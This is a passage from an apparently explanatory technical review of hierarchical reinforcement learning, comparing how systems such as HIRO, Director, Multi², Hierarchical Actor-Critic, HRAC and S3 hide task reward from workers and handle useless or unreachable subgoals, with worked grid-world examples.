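The reward is 1 if the new state s′ equals the subgoal, and 0.5 if s′ points in the same direction but is half or twice as long. Ordinary cosine similarity would give 1 in all three cases. The worker therefore has to match the subgoal's length as well as its direction.

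A distance-based reward like HIRO's worked substantially worse in Director. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because such a reward makes the worker match every part of the subgoal. With a product of the subgoal and state vectors, the manager can set some of the subgoal's numbers to zero and leave those parts of the state unspecified.

Director's manager receives the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The standard worker receives only the goal reward, although Hafner and colleagues also built a version that adds the task return at half weight. Both levels learn from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. Director cuts these sequences wherever the subgoal changes and estimates the worker's later rewards as if the current subgoal continued. As in HIRO, the worker is not rewarded for preparing for the manager's next subgoal.

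The feature channel, however, is open. The world model learns by reducing three kinds of error at once: errors in predicting its own next state, in reconstructing the image, and in predicting the task reward. The last of these adds

(predicted reward − actual reward)²

to the training loss. The worker reads the resulting features, and its goal reward is a comparison between two sets of them. The task reward can therefore affect which aspects of a situation the worker can distinguish and how much each one counts towards reaching a subgoal.

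Hafner and colleagues call the worker "task-agnostic", which is accurate for its reward but not for its features. They did not test a world model without the reward term, so the size of that term's effect on the features is unknown. It may be small, because the features must also support the reconstruction of whole images. In the ant mazes, the task reward is zero until the ant first touches the goal, so before then it can't add any information about the goal's location to the features.

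Director's advantage is also clearest in these mazes. It learned to reach the goal in all four, while the same kind of agent without a hierarchy succeeded only in the smallest. In another test, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and received no reward until it completed the whole sequence. Director solved every version, up to six pads. An agent without a hierarchy but with its own exploration bonus struggled with five pads and failed with six. These results show that an agent can succeed with a worker that gets no task reward, even if the worker's features depend on the task.

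### When the subgoal is almost the task

Director's subgoals can be decoded into images, and some of them come very close to describing the task. In Pong, the manager's subgoals show a higher score on the display, which the worker can only reach by beating the opponent. Hafner and colleagues observed that the manager often leaves the details to the worker in this way when a task is easy for the worker to learn.

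Something similar happens in a 3D maze where the agent jumps to a random location whenever it collects the reward object. The manager sets the animation that accompanies the jump as the subgoal, and the worker has to find the object to trigger that animation.

The reward channel is still closed in both cases. If Pong awarded the player a point but the display didn't change, the worker would earn nothing extra. If the display changed by mistake, the worker would be rewarded for getting closer to its subgoal. But as long as the display is accurate, the worker behaves much like one that earns the task reward. The input channel is open in this game because the score is part of the image. Even when the reward is hidden, a manager can give the worker nearly the whole task as one subgoal.

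### Multi² hides the task description instead

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) applies a two-level design to language models that act in text-based environments. A planner reads the task and the current observation and writes a subgoal in words. An executor then acts until it reports that the subgoal is complete. In one household task, the agent has to put a credit card on a shelf, and the planner's first subgoal is to retrieve the card, probably from a drawer. The executor's prompt contains this subgoal and the current observation but not the overall task, so the design hides information in Dayan and Hinton's sense.

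Whether the reward is hidden depends on the environment. In ScienceWorld, the agent does simple science experiments and receives a score between 0 and 1 that increases with progress. Park and Kwon use this score directly to train the executor. If the task is to boil water and the subgoal is to go to the kitchen, the executor's reward measures progress toward boiling water. The subgoal only helps the executor predict which actions will lead to reward, whereas in HIRO or Director it defines the worker's reward.

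The other two environments normally give a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks, the executor earns an extra reward of 1 whenever it completes a subgoal. Park and Kwon say the task-level reward stays unchanged, but they don't specify whether the executor also learns from it. In TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from recipes, they combine the subgoal rewards with the original reward for finishing the task. The last subgoal in TextCraft may also repeat the task almost word for word. In one training example, the task and the second of its two subgoals are both to craft green stained glass.

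The planner also differs from a usual manager, because it never learns from the task reward. It learns by imitating subgoals that Park and Kwon extracted from recorded conversations with GPT-4-Turbo. In ScienceWorld, this reverses the feudal arrangement, because only the lower level learns from the task reward. Park and Kwon found that this division scored 67.6% on familiar types of ScienceWorld task, compared with 57.6% when they trained both levels by reinforcement learning.

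Multi² mostly keeps task reward from leaking through shared features. The planner and the executor share one pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed during training. Each level trains its own *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, so the executor's rewards don't change the planner. When Park and Kwon made the two levels share an adapter, the ScienceWorld score fell from 67.6% to 52.5%, and success in TextCraft from 35.6% to 11.1%. A shared adapter has to serve two different jobs and two training methods, so these drops don't show that leaked task reward does any harm.

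### The systems compared

The 1992 maze system closes all three channels, and none of the later agents clearly does.

| System | Does the worker earn task reward? | Do the worker's inputs reveal the task? | Does the task reward train features the worker uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 maze system | No | Only through its command | No, each manager has its own table |
| FuN (standard) | Yes, along with the goal reward | Yes in the 3D tasks, which show the reward | Yes, through the shared perceptual module |
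| HIRO | No | Apparently, in the navigation tasks, which include the target location | No, it uses raw observations and separate networks |
| Director (standard) | No | In some tasks, such as Pong, which shows the score | Yes, through the world model |
| Multi² in ScienceWorld | Yes, the environment's progress score | Only through the subgoal and observation | Only in the executor's own adapter |
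| Multi² in ALFWorld | Unclear, but it earns subgoal rewards | Only through the subgoal and observation | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Multi² in TextCraft | Yes, along with subgoal rewards | Yes, when a subgoal repeats the task | Only in the executor's own adapter |

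## What does a worker do with a subgoal that does not help the task?

A worker that earns only goal reward pursues a subgoal that is useless to the task exactly as it would pursue a useful one. Its training doesn't distinguish between them, so it keeps pursuing useless subgoals until the manager learns to set different ones. This can still have some benefit, because the worker gets practice and the agent may come across places it would otherwise have missed.

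### Why the task reward doesn't change the worker's updates

Let θ stand for the worker's weights and π_θ(a | s, g) for its policy. The worker learns to maximise its expected discounted goal reward,

J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the goal reward at step t and E is an average over possible episodes. For the worker, the manager is just part of the environment. The standard policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is then

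∇J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ)],

where Gₜ is the discounted goal reward from step t onwards. Actions that lead to more goal reward become more likely, at the expense of actions that lead to less.

HIRO's worker pursues the same objective by learning Q-values from its goal rewards and shifting its policy towards actions with higher values. Neither worker learns from the task reward.

The delivery robot could have either of two jobs on the same floor. Handing over the parcel earns a reward of 1 in the first job and −1 in the second. If the robot gets the same inputs, subgoals and random draws in both jobs, and its episodes end at the same moments, the worker's weights change in exactly the same way.

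The task reward can affect the worker indirectly, because the manager's subgoals determine what the worker practises. Two managers with opposite rewards would soon set different subgoals, and their workers would learn different skills. But the reward never directly makes any of the worker's actions more or less likely.

The argument holds only if the worker's inputs don't reveal the task and the task reward isn't used to train the worker's features. Of the agents compared earlier, only Dayan and Hinton's maze system clearly meets both conditions. In HIRO and Director, changing the task could change the worker's updates through its inputs or features.

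*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) criticizes this separation because training the levels on separate objectives blocks corrective signals between them. If the robot fails to deliver because its worker took a poor route, the manager's estimates change, but the worker's route does not.

### A marker and a charger

Suppose the robot's battery is low. A charger is five cells to the east, and a painted marker, which does nothing, is five cells to the west. With HIRO's distance reward, the worker earns −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 on the way to the marker, then 0 per step for the rest of the ten steps, for a total of −10 before discounting. The trip to the charger also totals −10, whether the manager's reward for charging is 0, 3 or 300.

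Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, build this separation into their value function, which has one argument for the level currently making a decision and another for the task whose reward counts. The same ten moves can therefore have different values for the worker and the manager.

The manager's estimates are 8 for the marker and 3 for the charger. The first is a mistake, perhaps left over from random starting weights, and the second is correct. The manager always picks the subgoal with the higher estimate, and then updates that estimate with a learning rate of 0.5:

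new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (task reward − old estimate).

To keep the example simple, the robot starts from the same cell each time and the manager ignores rewards from later subgoals.

| Command | Estimate for marker | Estimate for charger | Manager's choice | Task reward | Worker's total goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | marker | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | marker | 0 | −10 |
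| 3 | 2 | 3 | charger | 3 | −10 |

The manager wastes two commands, or 20 steps, before it switches. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would waste ten commands. If a developer froze the manager's weights before the first command, its estimate would stay at 8 and the robot would go to the marker every time. The worker would still earn −10, its best possible score, so a developer who monitored only the goal reward would see nothing wrong.

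The worker's obedience also helps the manager correct its mistake. If the worker went to the charger whenever the manager chose the marker, the manager would receive 3 each time. Its estimate for the marker would fall from 8 to 5.5 to 4.25 and approach 3, never dropping below its estimate for the charger. The robot would get its charge, but the manager would never learn that the marker is worthless.

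### Penalties hidden from the worker

A subgoal can also be useful overall even if reaching it incurs task penalties. In HIRO's Ant Gather task, the manager receives a reward of 1 for each apple the ant touches and -1 for each bomb. The worker is not rewarded for apples or penalized for bombs, so it has no incentive to avoid a bomb on its way to the subgoal.

The worker has an incentive to go straight through the bomb. Suppose the subgoal is four units ahead, a bomb is two units ahead, and the ant moves one unit at a time along either axis. The direct path earns −3, −2, −1 and 0, a total of −6. If the ant steps aside, walks past the bomb and steps back into line at the end, it earns about −12. The detour reduces the worker's goal reward by about 6, while hitting the bomb does not reduce it.

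The ant's depth sensor may well show where the bombs are, but a worker that receives no penalty for hitting them has no reason to use that information to avoid them. The ant can learn to avoid bombs only through the manager's choice of subgoals, such as first to one side and then forward, unless the designer also gives the worker the penalty.

The manager's feedback is also coarse. It receives a single sum for every ten steps, so a path that touches one apple and one bomb earns 0, the same as a path that touches neither. The manager has to learn from many such sums which subgoals lead the ant past bombs. HIRO's score of 3.02 on this task doesn't show how well the manager learned this, because an agent that collected three apples would score the same as one that collected eight apples and five bombs.

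Some kinds of harm lower the worker's reward because they interfere with its subgoal. In HIRO's navigation tasks, for example, an episode continues after a fall, so an ant lying on its back keeps losing goal reward for being in the wrong posture. Harm that leaves the worker just as close to its subgoal does not affect its reward, even when it incurs a task penalty.

### What practice on useless subgoals is worth

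Dayan and Hinton conceded that learning every subtask can be very inefficient, but a trip to a useless place can still teach a worker how to move. A robot that has been to the marker has learned its way along the west corridor, which the manager may need later.

Such practice has limits. In the test described earlier, Nachum and colleagues froze a HIRO worker that had practised only on random subgoals. The agent did worse in the harder navigation tasks but better in Ant Gather.

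The Ant Gather result doesn't show that random practice was better than practice on the manager's subgoals, because freezing the worker also stopped it from changing and removed the random noise from its actions. Nachum and colleagues take the gain as a sign that their correction for a changing worker was imperfect. Random practice was evidently good enough for walking around in the open.

In another test, Nachum and colleagues relabelled the worker's stored experience with random subgoals. The agent learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. They suggest that the worker had to learn to reach almost any possible subgoal instead of just those its manager set, but they did not test this explanation.

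Both tests suggest that practice on arbitrary subgoals helps most early in training, when the worker can barely move. Later, it may take up training the worker needs for the manager's actual subgoals.

### The 2019 test of exploration

Useless subgoals can also help by taking the agent to new places. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much of the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploration. They compared four possible benefits:

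- *Temporally extended training*: the manager makes fewer decisions per episode, so rewards reach its earlier decisions sooner.
- *Temporally extended exploration*: the agent keeps to one choice for several steps and so travels further.
- *Semantic training*: it is easier to learn the value of "go east" than the value of a particular force on a leg joint.
- *Semantic exploration*: trying out random destinations covers more ground than trying out random joint forces.

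The experiments used four tasks with a simulated ant: Ant Maze, Ant Push and two in which the ant has to push a small block to a target. HIRO did well on them, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

One experiment separated training from exploration by training a "shadow" agent without hierarchy on 70% its own experience and 30% experience collected by HIRO. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have done badly, because it had to learn the task directly in terms of joint forces. But it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps. Another agent without hierarchy also learned from summed rewards but failed when it had only its own experience, so the experience HIRO collected seems to have made the difference.

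The experiment most relevant to useless subgoals replaced the hierarchy with two separate agents. The "explore" agent earned reward only for reaching subgoals, which a random process chose without regard to the task. The "exploit" agent learned from the task reward. At fixed intervals, control went at random to the explore agent, with probability 0.2, or the exploit agent, with probability 0.8. Both learned from the same replay buffer. The two agents matched HIRO on three of the four tasks and did worse only in the maze where the ant has to push a block.

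The result shows that subgoals chosen without regard to the task can still produce useful data. But the exploit agent earned the task reward directly, so it could learn from anything useful that the explore agent happened to do. In HIRO, only the manager can learn this way, so the result doesn't show that a worker without task reward makes the best use of that data.

In a further experiment, five agents took turns at random without subgoals, and all of them learned from the task reward. They also matched HIRO on three tasks, but not on Ant Push. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping to one behaviour for a while.

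Nachum and colleagues also merged HIRO's separate manager and worker networks into one network with two outputs, and performance fell. As with Multi²'s shared adapter, the drop doesn't show that leaked task reward is harmful.

They conclude that hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, and they limit this conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested. They did not test whether a worker's skills transfer to new tasks, which was one of Dayan and Hinton's main reasons for teaching the worker so many subtasks. A hierarchy can also make exploration worse, for example by sending a robot back to the same marker over and over. Klissarov and colleagues point to a 2008 study in which a structure that didn't fit the environment led to "pathologically bad exploration".

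### Tests of the exploration explanation since 2025

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, using NetHack, a dungeon game that takes tens of thousands of turns to win. Their manager sets the weights of five rewards instead of naming a place to reach, and the worker maximises the weighted sum for between 1 and 128 steps. One of the five is the task reward, which the agent earns by revealing new parts of the map. The others are for going up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience.

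Going up can be useful in NetHack, even though progress generally means going down, because the entrance to one branch of the dungeon, Sokoban, is a staircase leading up from a deeper level. The hierarchical agent found this branch roughly twice as often as the next best agent. It started more slowly than the other agents, overtook them at around 5 billion steps, and finished the 40 billion steps of training with a higher score.

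Matthews and colleagues then varied the manager's discount to see whether planning far ahead explained the advantage. It made little difference, and even with a discount close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent did better than a flat agent with a discount of 0.9995. Performance also generally improved as they gave the manager more rewards to combine. They infer that the gain could come from better exploration, but mostly by ruling out other explanations, and they did not run a test like the shadow-agent one. Their worker is also exposed to the task, because its mixture of rewards can include the task reward and it shares a network with the manager.

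*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* provides the strongest evidence against a purely exploration-based explanation. Its agents learned only from fixed datasets of up to a billion steps, without collecting their own experience, so better exploration can't explain any difference between them. Two-level policies still did much better than flat ones on some tasks. In a task with eight cubes, agents had trouble succeeding at all without a two-level policy. Multi-step rewards also helped, as they had in 2019, but on a different set of tasks.

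The data in these experiments came from scripts that wandered through mazes, moved random cubes and pressed random buttons. The lower policy in SHARSA, the paper's own method, learned by imitating the actions that led from one recorded state to another a fixed number of steps later. Although the movements it learned from were all unrelated to the final test, SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks. It didn't master all of them, and it relies on the scripts having taken nearly the best route over short distances.

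In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a lower model, without any reward, to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. They then froze it and used the task reward to train only an upper level, which steers the lower model by changing its internal activations. The combined system learned longer tasks, with the locations in new orders, where standard reinforcement learning on the same model failed. Kobayashi and colleagues report that it succeeded more often from the start and that, beyond this exploration benefit, it also learned more efficiently which choices had led to reward.

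This frozen lower level did well at navigation, whereas HIRO's did badly. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but what each lower level practised may partly explain the results. HIRO's worker practised on random subgoals, while the later model learned from experts heading for the same kinds of location that the new tasks required.

If the main benefit of keeping to a subgoal is exploration, an agent may not need to keep to it after training. Liu and Jing demonstrate this in a small grid where every step subtracts 1 from the score. A manager trained to keep to each subgoal scored −12 when it still did so after training, and −11 when it could choose again at every step. A manager trained to choose at every step scored −8. Liu and Jing recommend collecting experience with long commitments, but training the manager to choose freely at each step and deploying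 it that way. Their guarantee requires a manager that has learned the best choices for the conditions it trained under. Choosing at every step wouldn't help the robot whose manager is frozen with an estimate of 8 for the marker, because that manager would choose the marker every time.

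## What does a worker do with a subgoal it cannot reach?

How a worker responds to a subgoal it cannot reach depends on how it earns its goal reward. If the reward is minus the distance to the subgoal, the worker goes to the nearest point it can hold and stays there. If the reward comes only on arrival, failed attempts give the worker no useful signal, and its behaviour depends on what it has learned from other subgoals. The worker cannot reject the subgoal in either case, so most fixes train the manager to stop setting unreachable subgoals.

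### A subgoal behind a wall

Suppose the delivery robot is at (0, 0) and the manager sets the subgoal (0, 4), four cells to the north. A wall between rows 1 and 2 runs from x = −3 to x = 3, so the robot has to go around one end. As in HIRO, the worker's reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance left to the subgoal.

The robot can go one cell north and press against the wall, where it is three cells from the subgoal and earns −3 per step. Or it can take a 12-move detour, going one cell north, four east, one north past the end of the wall, and then west and north to the subgoal. Its distances from the subgoal after each move of the detour are 3, 3.16, 3.61, 4.24, 5, 4.47, 3.61, 2.83, 2.24, 1.41, 1 and 0.

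| Steps that count | Total for pressing against the wall | Total for the best detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | −33.6 |
| 11 | −33 | −34.6 |
| 12 | −36 | −34.6 |
| No limit, discount 0.95 | −60 | −28.0 |

If ten steps count, a well-trained worker stays at the wall. The detour would take it to (1, 3) by the tenth step, much closer to the subgoal, which might well be more useful to the manager. But the goal reward depends on the distance at every step, and the worker would lose more reward going round the wall than it would gain by ending closer. If 12 steps count, the detour gives more reward. Whether the worker treats the subgoal as reachable therefore depends on how many steps of reward count.

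That period can be longer than the goal interval. HIRO's worker learns as if its current subgoal would stay in place, so its discount determines how far ahead it looks. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) sets the worker's discount to 0.95 in its robot tasks. At that discount, with no time limit, the detour is worth more than twice as much as the wall.

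The worker may still never find the detour, because its first four steps east each lower the reward, and a worker that explores by making small random changes to its moves will rarely get all the way round. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to free workers from such traps. It predicts where the worker's next move would lead and rates that state with the manager's value estimates. At the wall, those estimates could favour a step east. But they are estimates of future task reward, so using them to guide the worker gives up reward hiding.

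If the subgoal is in a sealed room, the worker cannot reach it however long it has. It then earns the most reward by going to the nearest point where it can stay. A point it can reach only for a moment, such as the top of a jump, earns a good reward for one step, but the worker may lose more reward on the steps before and after.

### When only arrival counts

Now suppose the worker earns −1 for every step that doesn't reach the subgoal and 0 for the step that does. With ten steps, every attempt at (0, 4) totals −10, whether the worker presses against the wall, walks in circles or starts the detour.

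The policy gradient from earlier shows why the worker learns nothing from this. At any given step, the future reward Gₜ is the same whichever action the worker takes. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates for the different actions cancel out on average:

Σ π(a | s, g) ∇ log π(a | s, g) = ∇ Σ π(a | s, g) = ∇1 = 0.

The worker still acts, because its network produces an action for any subgoal. If the subgoal is an unreachable cell to the north, the worker may go north because that worked for nearby cells in that direction, or it may do something that makes no sense.

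One advantage of this reward over the distance reward is that it doesn't penalise the detour for leading away from the subgoal. If the worker has 12 steps and completes the detour once by luck, the reward reinforces that route. But reaching the subgoal the first time is difficult, because the reward gives no guidance until then.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic sets a time limit

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) defines the kind of time-out that Dayan and Hinton left unspecified, for an agent called Hierarchical Actor-Critic.

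Each level below the top has at most H attempts to reach its subgoal. When it succeeds or runs out of attempts, the level above sets another. Each of the worker's attempts is one move, while each of a middle level's attempts is a subgoal it sets for the level below. With H = 10, a three-level agent can therefore take up to 100 moves on one subgoal from the top. Levy and colleagues used H = 10 with three levels and generally between 20 and 30 with two in their simulated robot tasks.

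Every level receives −1 for an action that leaves its goal unreached and 0 for one that reaches it. Only the top level has the task as its goal. The worker's attempts end early if the agent reaches a higher level's goal, but this does not change the worker's reward.

### Hindsight actions and the gap they leave

Hierarchical Actor-Critic stores *hindsight action transitions* for the manager, in which the state the worker reached replaces the subgoal the manager set. This keeps the manager from rejecting good subgoals because the worker failed to reach them early in training.

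Suppose the manager sets (0, 4) with H = 10 and the robot ends up at (0, 1). The manager's record then contains:

- state: (0, 0)
- subgoal: (0, 1)
- reward: −1, because the task is not finished
- next state: (0, 1)

The record would be the same if the manager had set (0, 1) as the subgoal and a perfect worker had reached it, so it stays correct as the worker improves. This requires the manager's reward to depend only on where the robot ends up, because a perfect worker might have taken a different path.

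The agent relabels the worker's records too, so the worker learns from its attempt at (0, 4) how to reach (0, 1), but not how to reach (0, 4).

Levy and colleagues point out a serious flaw in using hindsight alone. The manager's records contain only subgoals that the worker reached within H attempts, because hindsight replaces each missed subgoal with the place where the robot stopped. With H = 10, the manager therefore has no record of what happens when it asks for (0, 4) from (0, 0), and its network extrapolates the value of (0, 4) from nearby subgoals. If (0, 1) has a higher value than (0, 0), the network may assign (0, 4) a higher value still. The manager picks the subgoal with the highest value, so it can keep asking for (0, 4) without ever learning that the request fails.

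### Testing subgoals

Levy and colleagues added *subgoal testing* to close this gap. In their experiments, the agent tests 30% of the subgoals it sets. During a test, the levels below must follow their current policies without the random noise they normally add to explore. If they miss the subgoal, the manager gets an extra record that keeps the original subgoal and gives it a reward of −H, with a discount of 0 so that later rewards can't offset the penalty.

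With H = 10, the penalty is −10. A reachable subgoal that starts a three-subgoal route to the goal is worth about −2, because the first two subgoals earn −1 each and the last earns 0. Levy and colleagues also keep all value estimates between −H and 0, so no subgoal can be valued below one that has failed its tests.

The effect of testing depends on how far away the subgoal is and on what the worker can do:

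- *The subgoal is more than H moves away, even for a perfect worker.* The manager receives only penalty records for it, so its value goes to −H. This is the case for (0, 4) when H = 10.
- *The subgoal is within H moves and the current worker can reach it.* Testing has little or no effect, because the worker passes the tests.
- *The subgoal is within H moves but the current worker can't reach it yet.* The value becomes a weighted average of the hindsight value and −H. This is the case for (0, 4) when H = 12 and the worker hasn't learned the detour.

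In the third case, hindsight records usually outnumber penalty records, because the agent makes a hindsight record after every subgoal and a penalty record only after a failed test. If a subgoal has a hindsight value of −2 and one record in ten is a penalty of −10, its average value is −2.8. The manager then slightly prefers subgoals that the worker can already reach, but it doesn't rule this one out.

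Levy and colleagues compared the procedure with two altered versions in a three-level agent. The first had no subgoal testing, and its upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in H attempts. These subgoals ended up with high values. The second, which penalized the manager for every missed subgoal even when the levels below were exploring, also did much worse than the standard version. Levy and colleagues suggest that noise from this exploration made distant subgoals look harder to reach than they were, so the upper levels set close ones and had to learn longer sequences of them.

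For small grid worlds, Levy and colleagues store values in a table and do not test subgoals. They start every value at or below the worst result a useful subgoal could have, so a subgoal the worker never reaches keeps its low value. Low starting values are less dependable in a neural network, because learning about one subgoal changes the values of others.

Subgoal testing directly affects only the manager's learning, because the penalty goes only into the manager's memory. If the manager sets (0, 4) as the subgoal again, the worker tries to reach it just as it would have without the test. The worker benefits indirectly, because it spends less time on unreachable subgoals once the manager has learned to avoid them.

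Hierarchical Actor-Critic did significantly better than HIRO on three simulated robot tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with an arm, and walking an ant to a target. That doesn't show how much subgoal testing helped, because HIRO also lacks the two kinds of hindsight. In an outside test, *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) found that Hierarchical Actor-Critic succeeded in 82% of attempts in a simple maze but in none in a more complex one. HIRO succeeded in 91% and 68%, with the help of a distance-based task reward. Neither agent ever succeeded in flipped, rotated or backward versions of the mazes.

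### Restricting the manager to nearby subgoals

Another approach is to prevent the manager from setting distant subgoals. FuN's subgoals are directions, so they can't be too far away, but a wall can still block them. If the robot is told to go north and a wall is in the way, no move takes it north, and the goal reward doesn't encourage it to go to either end of the wall.

HIRO's 10-unit limit on each horizontal axis only roughly controls the straight-line distance to a subgoal, as Zhang and colleagues note, and that distance can be a poor guide to the number of steps. HIRO's limit would allow the subgoal behind the wall, which is four cells away in a straight line but takes 12 moves to reach.

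Zhang and colleagues therefore define the distance between two states, d_st, as the smallest expected number of steps from one to the other under any policy. A subgoal is *k-step adjacent* if d_st is at most k, where k is the goal interval. In an open room, the adjacent region is a diamond of cells around the robot. Near the wall, the region includes fewer cells on the far side.

They prove that a manager restricted to this region can do as well as an unrestricted one. A distant subgoal only affects the next k moves, after which the manager chooses again, so any subgoal that produces the same k moves is just as good. With k = 10, the manager can replace (0, 4) with (1, 3), where the detour has taken the robot after ten moves.

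The proof has three conditions:

- Each action has a fixed result, with no randomness.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The worker is optimal, in the sense that it always takes a shortest path in steps.

The second condition fails in tasks like Ant Push, where the ant can't undo a wrong push. The third fails for some workers with a distance reward, even well-trained ones. Suppose the manager sets (1, 3) as the subgoal and the worker's reward is summed over ten steps. Pressing against the wall just below that cell earns about −20.2, while walking to the cell earns about −20.7, so the worker stays at the wall even though it could reach the cell in exactly ten steps. The manager has to pick a subgoal closer along the route, such as (4, 1), the cell just below the gap at the end of the wall.

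In practice, the agent has to learn which subgoals are adjacent. Zhang and colleagues call their version HRAC. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of visited positions and marks a pair as adjacent if the robot ever got from one to the other within k steps. Because the worker keeps changing during training, the table combines what many versions of it could do. HRAC then trains a network to predict these entries, including for new positions, and adds a penalty to the manager's training objective:

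penalty = η × max(d_st / k − 1, 0).

The practical version uses the network's estimate in place of the true d_st. For (0, 4) and k = 10, the term in brackets is 12/10 − 1 = 0.2, and for any subgoal within ten moves it is 0. The coefficient η, which Zhang and colleagues set to 20, weights the penalty against the task reward.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRAC with HIRO and three other agents on two grid tasks and three ant tasks, with five runs each. HRAC learned faster and scored higher on four of the five tasks. On the grid maze, where the task reward already guides the agent at every step, it did about as well as HIRO. A version with a perfect adjacency table, taken directly from the environment, did about as well as the standard one, so errors in the learned table had little effect. Another version, which replaced the penalty in the objective with a manager reward of −1 for each non-adjacent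 subgoal, did worse. They attribute this to the stronger training signal from a penalty that the network can minimize by gradient descent.

The tests of HRAC also included randomness, which the proof excludes. In the grid tasks, a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Three further tests added noise to the ant's position at every step, and HRAC still did better than HIRO at the highest noise level.

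The restriction helps the worker too, because it only has to learn to reach nearby subgoals reliably. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), a later paper on the same method, also makes this point. The worker reaches these subgoals more often, so it gets a clearer training signal.

Christen and colleagues restrict the manager in a similar way but give it a map. It rates every position on the map, multiplies the ratings by a bell-shaped mask centred on the agent, and picks the position with the highest result. The mask estimates how far this particular agent can move.

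### Strict Subgoal Execution ends the episode on failure

In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) let the manager choose any point on the map, however far away, and require the worker to reach it. They object to hindsight relabeling at the manager's level because it turns every failed attempt into a success at reaching somewhere else. They argue that the manager then keeps choosing ineffective subgoals and makes far more decisions than it needs to.

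The agent covers the map with a grid of landmarks. When the manager sets a subgoal, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a chain of landmarks leading to it, and the worker heads for them one at a time. The worker earns 0 when it is close enough to the current landmark and −1 otherwise. A trip can take any number of steps, but it counts as a failure if the robot doesn't move for 500 steps.

The manager's memory holds three kinds of record:

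- *Success*: the worker reached the subgoal. The record contains the task reward collected on the way, and the episode continues.
- *Failure*: the worker missed the subgoal. The record keeps the original subgoal, gives it a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so the manager loses all later reward.
- *Partial success*: the worker missed the subgoal but reached at least one landmark. An extra record treats the last landmark it reached as the subgoal.

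If the robot sets off for (0, 4) and gets stuck after reaching a landmark at (4, 1), the manager learns that (0, 4) failed and that (4, 1) worked. Recording the partial success is a limited form of hindsight action, but unlike pure hindsight, the method also keeps the failure in memory with its original subgoal. A reward of 0 only discourages the manager if success earns more than 0, so the method suits tasks with sparse positive rewards. In a task where every step earns a negative reward, ending the episode early could give the highest total reward available.

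The agent also uses failures to choose safer routes. It multiplies the cost of entering a landmark by

max(1, 5 × failure rate),

where the failure rate is the number of failures in that part of the map divided by the number of visits. A rate of 10% changes nothing, while a rate of 40% doubles the cost. Routes that pass close to a wall where the robot often gets stuck become more expensive, but the robot can still use them if there is no other way.

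The manager's discount is 0.4 per subgoal, so a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes with the first subgoal and 0.16 if it comes with the third. This encourages the manager to set a few distant subgoals, whereas HRAC's manager has to set many close ones.

Hwang and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks: five ant mazes, two in which the ant has to collect keys first, and two with a robot arm. Over five runs per task, it had a higher success rate or learned faster than seven earlier methods, including HIRO and HRAC. In the hardest key task, the ant learned in about 3 million steps to collect two keys and reach the goal with only three subgoals. The agent failed to learn this task when the three kinds of record were replaced with ordinary ones or with standard hindsight relabelling.

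This is good evidence that recording failures matters in this design. It doesn't show that hindsight actions fail in general, because this manager makes only a few decisions per episode and depends on each one. The agent also relies heavily on a map of possible subgoals and a route planner. With nearby landmarks to aim for, its worker rarely faces a subgoal like the original one behind the wall.

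### S3 penalises unpredictable results

*S3* (2026) starts from the idea that two subgoals can both be reachable while one is much more reliable. In its example, the worker can reach either a narrow doorway or a nearby hallway junction, but it may fail to get through the doorway. The manager should therefore prefer the junction unless the doorway is worth the risk.

The agent trains a network to predict where the worker will be c steps after receiving a given subgoal. The prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent separate outcomes, such as "through the door" and "stuck in front of it". The agent measures the prediction's spread by summing the variances of the state's coordinates. Suppose the two outcomes at the door are equally likely and four cells apart. Each is then two cells from the average position, so the variance is 2² = 4. If the worker reliably gets to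 within a fraction of a cell of the junction, the variance there is close to 0.

The manager's reward for a subgoal is the task reward plus

β × (variance of the previous subgoal − variance of this one),

where β sets the strength of the bonus. Moving from a reliable subgoal to an unreliable one lowers the reward, and moving back raises it. Over an episode most of these terms cancel out, and *S3* argues on this basis that the bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

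*S3* adds this bonus to HRAC and compares the result with HRAC alone and with HIRO. The figures are mean success rates over five runs after 5 million steps, with standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
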